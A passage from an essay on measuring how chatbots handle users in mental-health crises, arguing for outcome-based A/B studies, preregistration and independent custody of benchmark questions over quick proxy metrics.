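A third defence is that better measurements take too long. This is true when a company has to decide within days whether to release a model. Pombal and colleagues openly describe their scores as a proxy for whether patients get better. But lack of time only excuses relying on quick metrics before a release. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, and OpenAI could have followed up consenting users since then while still running its quick tests.

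Preventing the worst failures should come first, because a reply that helps someone end their life matters more than many dull ones. Every model should have to meet a minimum standard for avoiding harm, but evaluations should also measure how well models do above it. The models tested in DistressBench, for example, avoided harmful content far more reliably than they de-escalated.

How much work remains on preventing harm depends on which behaviours count as harmful. ImpactBench's ten models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided bad behaviours, but by only 15.9 points in how often they showed good ones. Its bad behaviours include doing a student's task for them, which most people would consider much less serious than encouraging suicide. A company could truthfully say that harm avoidance is nearly solved if it used a narrow list of harms, and its critics could truthfully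 disagree if they used a broader one.

### Bringing the metrics closer to patients

Companies already do one of the hardest parts of an outcome study when they assign users at random in an A/B test. They could also ask consenting users in both groups to fill in a depression questionnaire at the start and again a month later.

With 1,600 people in each group, the study could detect a small difference. To get that many, the company would have to invite 320,000 people if one in every hundred completed both questionnaires, or about 0.03% of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week. The volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but random assignment would still make the comparison fair unless more people dropped out of one group than the other.

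After a crisis conversation, the company could ask users whether they had contacted anyone. Suppose that 33% of users who see a crisis line go on to contact a helpline, friend or doctor, and that better wording would raise this to 40%. A trial would need about 740 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Both groups would have to receive the crisis line, and clinicians would have to be ready to respond if someone's answers were alarming. The trial couldn't show whether the new wording saved lives, but it would be more informative than counting the replies that contain a phone number.

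Preregistration would make it harder to present results selectively, because researchers would publish a study's main measure, denominator and planned analysis before seeing any results. With a public plan for the Ash audit or OpenAI's October 2025 tests, readers would know which of several possible figures the researchers had committed to. Without one, a company that checks ten independent measures of a model that hasn't changed has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

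An independent organization could also hold the test questions. Rein and colleagues and Vowels and colleagues already withhold test material from developers, but readers then have to trust the test makers, including a company that Meta partly owns. A university, a regulator or a nonprofit such as Transluce would be more credible if it disclosed its funding and its agreements with the companies it tested.

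Even an independent keeper of the test questions has to send them to a company's servers to evaluate its model, and the company may store them. A zero-retention agreement would reduce this risk. The keeper could also use each set of questions only once and then publish it, so that clinicians and people who have turned to chatbots in a crisis could judge whether the questions were worth asking.
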